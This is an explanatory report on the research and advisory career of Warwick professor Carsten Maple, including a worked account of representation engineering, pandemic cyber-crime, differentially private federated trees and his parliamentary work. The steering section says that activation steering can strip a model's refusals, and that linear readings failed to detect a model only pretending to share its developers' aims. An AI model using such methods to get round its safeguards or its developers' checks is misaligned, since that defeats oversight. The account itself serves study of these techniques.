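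The scheme depends on estimating $p$, which is difficult for new systems with a short history of failures. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent. The finance workshop had pointed out that only a handful of companies can supply the largest models. If a thousand policyholders use the same model, one flaw could produce a thousand claims at once. Insurance may also make a firm less careful, unless the insurer keeps checking the firm's systems.

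### The edge hub

Maple directs research innovation at the National Edge Artificial Intelligence Hub (EDGE-AI). Edge AI runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a camera or a car. This saves time, as the roadside key servers did in Maple's PETRAS vehicle project, and can protect privacy. However, an attacker may be able to get hold of the device, and a small computer has little computing power to spare for security. It is unclear when Maple took up the post and what it involves from day to day.

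### Steering a model from the inside

Maple and eight co-authors surveyed representation engineering in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, February 2025), which they called the first study to review the subject. Representation engineering means reading or changing a language model's behaviour through its internal activations rather than its prompts. Maple is listed last, and the first author, Lukasz Bartoszcze, is at the company Wisent AI and the University of Warwick.

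As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The survey's methods depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as honesty corresponds at least roughly to a direction in that space.

To find the direction, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, for example by asking for an honest answer and then for a lie. They record the activations at the same layer and average the differences:

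$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the honest and dishonest prompts of pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs.

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers. Two honest prompts give (3, 1) and (4, 3), and their dishonest partners give (1, 2) and (2, 2). The differences are (2, −1) and (2, 1), which average to $v = (2, 0)$, so the honesty direction in this model lies along the first number.

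To read a new activation, say (1, 4), researchers measure its position along that direction, which is 1. The honest examples averaged 3.5 and the dishonest ones 1.5, so this one looks dishonest. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the activation becomes (3, 4), which is on the honest side of the halfway point, 2.5. The model continues from the altered numbers, so its next words may change, although nobody has retrained it.

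Averaging is the simplest of several methods. Some researchers look for the direction along which the differences vary most. Others train a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones, and intervene only in the parts of the model where the classifier performs best.

The main attraction of steering is that it needs far less computing power than retraining. Bartoszcze and his co-authors also report that the averaging method outperformed written instructions to the model, and that it can add to the effect of retraining. Other methods reduced false answers or interrupted harmful ones before the model finished them. However, in many of the truthfulness tests, researchers took the direction from one part of a question set and tried it on another part of the same set, so success is weak evidence that the method would work on a different kind of question.

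Some of the open problems come from the hypothesis itself. According to the survey, there is much stronger support for the claim that some concepts are linear than that all are. Researchers have found that a model trained on a board game stored the state of the board in a more complicated form. Models also seem to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a push towards honesty may affect something unrelated. Combining two pushes can have unpredictable results, and steering can make a model less fluent or less capable.

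Steering can also help an attacker. Someone with access to a model's activations can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests, or recover information that its developers tried to remove. The readings also cannot guarantee that a model is honest. The survey cites early experiments in which simple linear readings were not enough to detect a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims.

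Bartoszcze and his co-authors overstate their case when they suggest that such representations determine whether a model merely repeats its data or works like a human brain. Steering experiments show only that a direction influences what a model writes.

The last author listed on a computer science paper is often a senior researcher who supervised or advised. Maple may have had that role on the survey, since Bartoszcze is also affiliated with Warwick, but other arrangements are common. His position in the list doesn't show how much of the survey he wrote or whether he proposed any of its ideas. His role in the finance report is clearer, because he was a corresponding author and the subject matched his part in FAIR.

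### His views on AI risk and regulation

Maple's recent public comments on AI are mostly short statements in Warwick's press releases. In July 2025 he said that AI had never advanced so rapidly, that it promised significant economic and social benefits, and that "we need to harness this power" without causing harm. He wants developers to be able to give guarantees about the security, privacy, fairness and resilience of their systems.

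His later statements add little. Warwick used the same two sentences from him for RAISE-Fin in November 2025 and a project on national governance in February 2026. In them, he describes his group's aim as the "confident and responsible design and deployment of AI".

Maple leads Warwick's part of the governance project, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, Nanyang Technological University and Carnegie Mellon University. They intend to build a framework to help any country design its own national AI plan, covering everything from raw materials and infrastructure to models and applications, according to the University of Warwick's *Supporting the UK's mission for advanced research in responsible AI* (2026). The funding is modest, with 11 institutions sharing £200,000, or about £18,000 each on average.

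The clearest position on regulation under his name is the finance report's call for harmonised international rules. He signed the report with more than 20 contributors, so this position may be a compromise. He and eight co-authors wrote in the survey that language models could eventually surpass human intelligence, but he has not repeated this in his own statements about these projects. He also has not discussed in those statements whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or supported or opposed a particular AI law.

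## Whom does he publish with, and whom does he advise?

Maple has published roughly one paper every two weeks since 2014, a rate that would be hard to sustain without many co-authors. CPHC credited him with over 150 peer-reviewed papers in January 2014, and GASA credited him with over 450 in about 2025, an increase of some 300 in eleven or twelve years.

These totals are rounded and rise unevenly. Warwick already credited him with over 200 papers in a press comment from late 2014, so either he published about 50 papers in ten months or the January figure was out of date. The totals also don't measure how much of each paper he wrote.

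Academic Influence, a website that ranks researchers, lists a 2012 survey of localisation in wireless sensor networks first among Maple's works, with 260 citations, and a 2020 study of cyber-crime during the COVID-19 pandemic second, with 249. Its counts are undated and probably old, so the order may have changed. Both works bring together what other people had found or reported. Researchers often cite such papers for background, so the counts are better evidence of usefulness than of originality.

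Localisation means working out where each sensor in a network is. A reading of temperature or vibration is little use if nobody knows where it came from, but a satellite receiver in every sensor would cost money and drain batteries. One common solution is to give a few sensors, called anchors, known positions and calculate the rest. If a sensor at $(x, y)$ measures its distance $d_i$ from each of three anchors at $(x_i, y_i)$, its position has to satisfy

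$$(x - x_i)^2 + (y - y_i)^2 = d_i^2, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

Each equation describes a circle around an anchor, and the sensor is where the three circles cross. Real measurements contain errors, so the circles rarely meet at one point and the network has to calculate a best estimate.

### The study of pandemic cyber-crime

*Cyber Security in the Age of COVID-19* (Lallie, Shepherd and colleagues, 2020) presents a timeline of attacks that exploited the pandemic. Its seven authors came from five British universities, and three of them, Harjinder Singh Lallie, Gregory Epiphaniou and Maple, worked at WMG.

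From mid-March to mid-May 2020 they searched for reports of attacks in several languages, using four search engines, including China's Baidu. They accepted news stories, security companies' reports, blogs and social media posts. They ended the timeline at 31 March because they believed they had enough attacks by then to be representative. They sorted the attacks using the Crown Prosecution Service's categories of cyber-crime.

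The main finding was that 37 of the 43 attacks (86%) involved phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get the victim to click a link or hand over information. Malicious software featured in 28 attacks and financial fraud in 15. The first reported attack came about 30 days after the first case in China, but three or four new ones appeared on some later days.

Lallie and colleagues also recorded the order of the steps in each attack. In the most common sequence, seen in ten attacks, a phishing message installed malicious software, which led to fraud. Knowing the order helps defenders because they can break the sequence at any step. An email filter might catch the message, antivirus software might block the program, or a bank might question the payment.

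The British attacks were simpler. All 17 the team analysed involved phishing, 16 ended in fraud and none used malicious software. The researchers suggested that such software takes more time and skill to prepare, whereas these criminals were reacting to the news. On 19 March 2020 the government announced help for children who would miss free school meals. Five days later, parents were receiving texts offering the help in return for their bank details.

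The evidence that scams followed announcements is weaker than this example suggests. The study lists relevant announcements on 19, 23, 24 and 25 March, so any scam launched from 19 to 29 March would have come within four days of one by chance. Some of the dates are also doubtful. A text message demanding a fine for breaking lockdown is dated 25 March in one place and 27 March in another. According to the study, a scam about the job retention scheme appeared two days after the government announced the scheme on 17 April, but ministers first announced it on 20 March and only extended it in April. Lallie and colleagues called the correlation loose and wanted more work before anyone tried to build a predictive model from it.

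The 86% is a share of reported attacks. A phishing message may reach thousands of people, any of whom can report it, while a company with an intruder in its network may not notice or may keep quiet. Maple's 2010 breach report, which relied on forensic investigations, had nearly the opposite bias.

### Epiphaniou and Cormode

Epiphaniou's and Maple's interests overlapped before the pandemic, since Epiphaniou also co-authored Alkhateeb's 2016 paper on cyberstalking. They were fifth and sixth of the seven authors on the COVID-19 study, which contains no account of how the team divided the work.

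Graham Cormode is a professor in Warwick's computer science department and, according to the university, a member of the research centre Maple leads. He and Maple wrote *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* (2022) with Samuel Maddock, Tianhao Wang and Somesh Jha. In federated learning, several organisations train one model while each keeps its own data and sends only summaries. Differential privacy adds random noise to what they release, so the result would be almost the same with or without any one person's record.

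Formally, a training method $M$ is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, including your record can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

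A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a customer has missed a payment. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees often do very well on data in tables, the form of most bank and hospital records. Privacy is difficult because each new tree uses the same records again and reveals a little more about them. If the total amount revealed is limited, a model with more trees needs more noise in each. One way to reveal less is to choose some of the questions at random, because a choice that ignores the data reveals nothing about it.

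Earlier researchers had mostly protected federated trees with encryption, which hides the summaries from the other participants, but the finished model can still reveal something about the people in the data. Maple, Cormode and their co-authors built a general framework for differentially private trees and found that carefully chosen techniques could keep the models highly accurate under strong privacy. This is directly relevant to the dilemma over pooling banks' data in Maple's finance project.

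Warwick's directory of WMG's cyber security group lists Maddock as a PGR (postgraduate researcher). The university lists Lukasz Bartoszcze, first author of the representation engineering survey, the same way. This makes it more likely that Maple had a senior role on both papers, though the directory doesn't name anyone's supervisor.

### The Cambridge affiliations

GASA and the Singapore FinTech Festival list Maple's titles at Cambridge's Judge Business School and Computer Laboratory in almost the same words. Both probably used the same biography, so neither independently confirms the titles. Titles like these usually give a researcher access to colleagues and seminars without a salaried post. Neither listing names a host or a project, but Jon Crowcroft, his Cambridge partner in the digital identity work, may be his connection there.

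### Evidence to Parliament

CSaP says Maple has given evidence to "government committees" on anonymity and child safety online. By 2025, GASA listed the subjects as safety, security, privacy and identity. The broader list may reflect new appearances or just new wording. Neither organisation names a committee, gives a date or reports what he argued, and it isn't clear whether these were committees of Parliament, which are separate from the government.

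There is better evidence of his influence on one MP. Nadine Dorries, then the Conservative member for Mid Bedfordshire, opened a debate on cyberstalking on 6 May 2014 and told the House that she had consulted him. Her speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th May 2014* (2014), includes his definition of cyberstalking as one or more people becoming "obsessively fixated" with someone and pursuing them electronically, causing "life-altering degrees of distress or fear".

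This definition separates stalking from ordinary online abuse, as Dorries intended, but it is hard to meet because it depends partly on the stalker's state of mind. A victim can describe the fear but may be unable to show that an anonymous sender is fixated. Someone who torments a former partner only to extract money might fall outside it. The wording may be Dorries's own, since she was paraphrasing.

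She also used the National Centre for Cyberstalking Research's findings. In one of its surveys, stalkers had reached about one in four victims through their workplace or work contact details, and 61% of respondents either had no workplace policy on stalking or didn't know of one. She said the ECHO survey had found symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in half of those stalked both online and offline. That is well above the 2011 report's figure for all harassed respondents, so her figure may come from a subgroup or a later round.

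Dorries asked the government to make police training on cyberstalking mandatory. In Bedfordshire, 370 officers had completed an online course, and she said that Maple and his university were also working on police training. She spoke about anonymous email services and proxy servers, which hide a user's location, but did not attribute those remarks to Maple, so they can't be treated as his evidence on anonymity.

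### Privacy and the killing of Lee Rigby

Maple commented on surveillance under his own name later that year. In late November 2014, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported on the murder of Lee Rigby, a British soldier killed by two men in London in May 2013. Maple responded in the University of Warwick's *Intelligence gathering isn’t easy*. Dorries had still placed him at Bedfordshire in May 2014, so he probably moved to Warwick between then and his response.

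He said it was no surprise that MI5, the domestic security service, could not have prevented the killing. Intelligence officers have to judge from incomplete data how dangerous a person is, and some of those judgements will be wrong. A bill then before Parliament would make certain companies keep records of their users' communications, and some people had said this might have saved Rigby. Maple replied that nobody could know, because the authorities don't always act at once on the information they have. He also accepted that intelligence had stopped other attacks. He concluded that any data collection needed "appropriate oversight" to keep it in proportion to the threat.

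Maple was right to be cautious about the bill, but the committee took a firmer view of the case. It found that one of the killers had discussed murdering a soldier in an online exchange, which MI5 saw only after the attack, and that earlier access might well have allowed MI5 to prevent it. But the exchange mattered because of what the man wrote, which a record of who contacted whom would not have included. Maple didn't say who should provide oversight or how they should decide what was proportionate, which are the hardest parts of the problem.

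### Police, professional and commercial roles

Some of the advisory roles in Maple's biographies have ended. Plenitude Consulting, for example, describes him as working with the Association of Chief Police Officers, which closed in 2015, and the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, which the government abolished in 2016. The same list appears in Warwick's 2014 comment.

| Body | Maple's role | Date of the evidence | Status in December 2026 |
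|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Chief Police Officers | Worked with it | 2014 | Past |
| Crown Prosecution Service, Ministry of Justice | Worked with them | January 2014 | Probably past |
| Information Assurance Advisory Council | Worked with it | January 2014 | Probably past |
| College of Policing, Interpol, Equality and Human Rights Commission | Worked with them | Late 2014 | Unclear |
| British Computer Society | Fellow; member of its security group | January 2014 | Fellowship probably continues |
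| Council of Professors and Heads of Computing | Vice chair, then chair | Chair at some point in 2016-2019 | Past |
| Protection Against Stalking, a charity | Trustee | By 2017 | Unclear |
| Plenitude Consulting | Senior Technical Advisor | Probably by August 2024 | Commercial; apparently current |

"Worked with" could mean anything from a single meeting to years of advice, and the biographies give no details. The training that Dorries mentioned is the only specific example of police work. CPHC also lists Maple as a chartered IT professional and a certified ethical hacker, someone with a qualification in breaking into systems with the owner's permission.

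Maple's best-documented professional office is at the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing. The Family Online Safety Institute calls him the council's chair in a biography from the time of the PETRAS hub. A copy of an old Wikipedia entry, whose references an editor checked in September 2017, lists him as vice-chair and also mentions the charity trusteeship. He presumably rose from vice-chair to chair, and the biographies from about 2025 mention neither office.

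Older biographies also list him as a board member of Zenzic, which coordinates British work on self-driving vehicles, and the IoT Security Foundation, which publishes guidance for companies that make connected products. Both roles fit his PETRAS research, but his biographies from GASA and Singapore FinTech Festival don't mention them, so he may have left the boards.

Maple advises the AI assurance team at Plenitude, a consultancy that advises financial firms on financial crime. FinTech Global reports that he also advises many banking organisations on security, privacy and AI, and that he gave a keynote speech at the Building Societies Association's annual conference. It doesn't name the banking organisations or say whether they pay him. CSaP also mentions his advice to directors of "multibillion pound private organisations" but doesn't name them.

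Such work is common among engineering professors, and it can keep their research close to real problems. It may also give Maple an interest in the outcome of his research. His research on finance and insurance supports wider testing of AI systems. If regulators or insurers required such tests, consultancies that sell AI assurance would gain customers.
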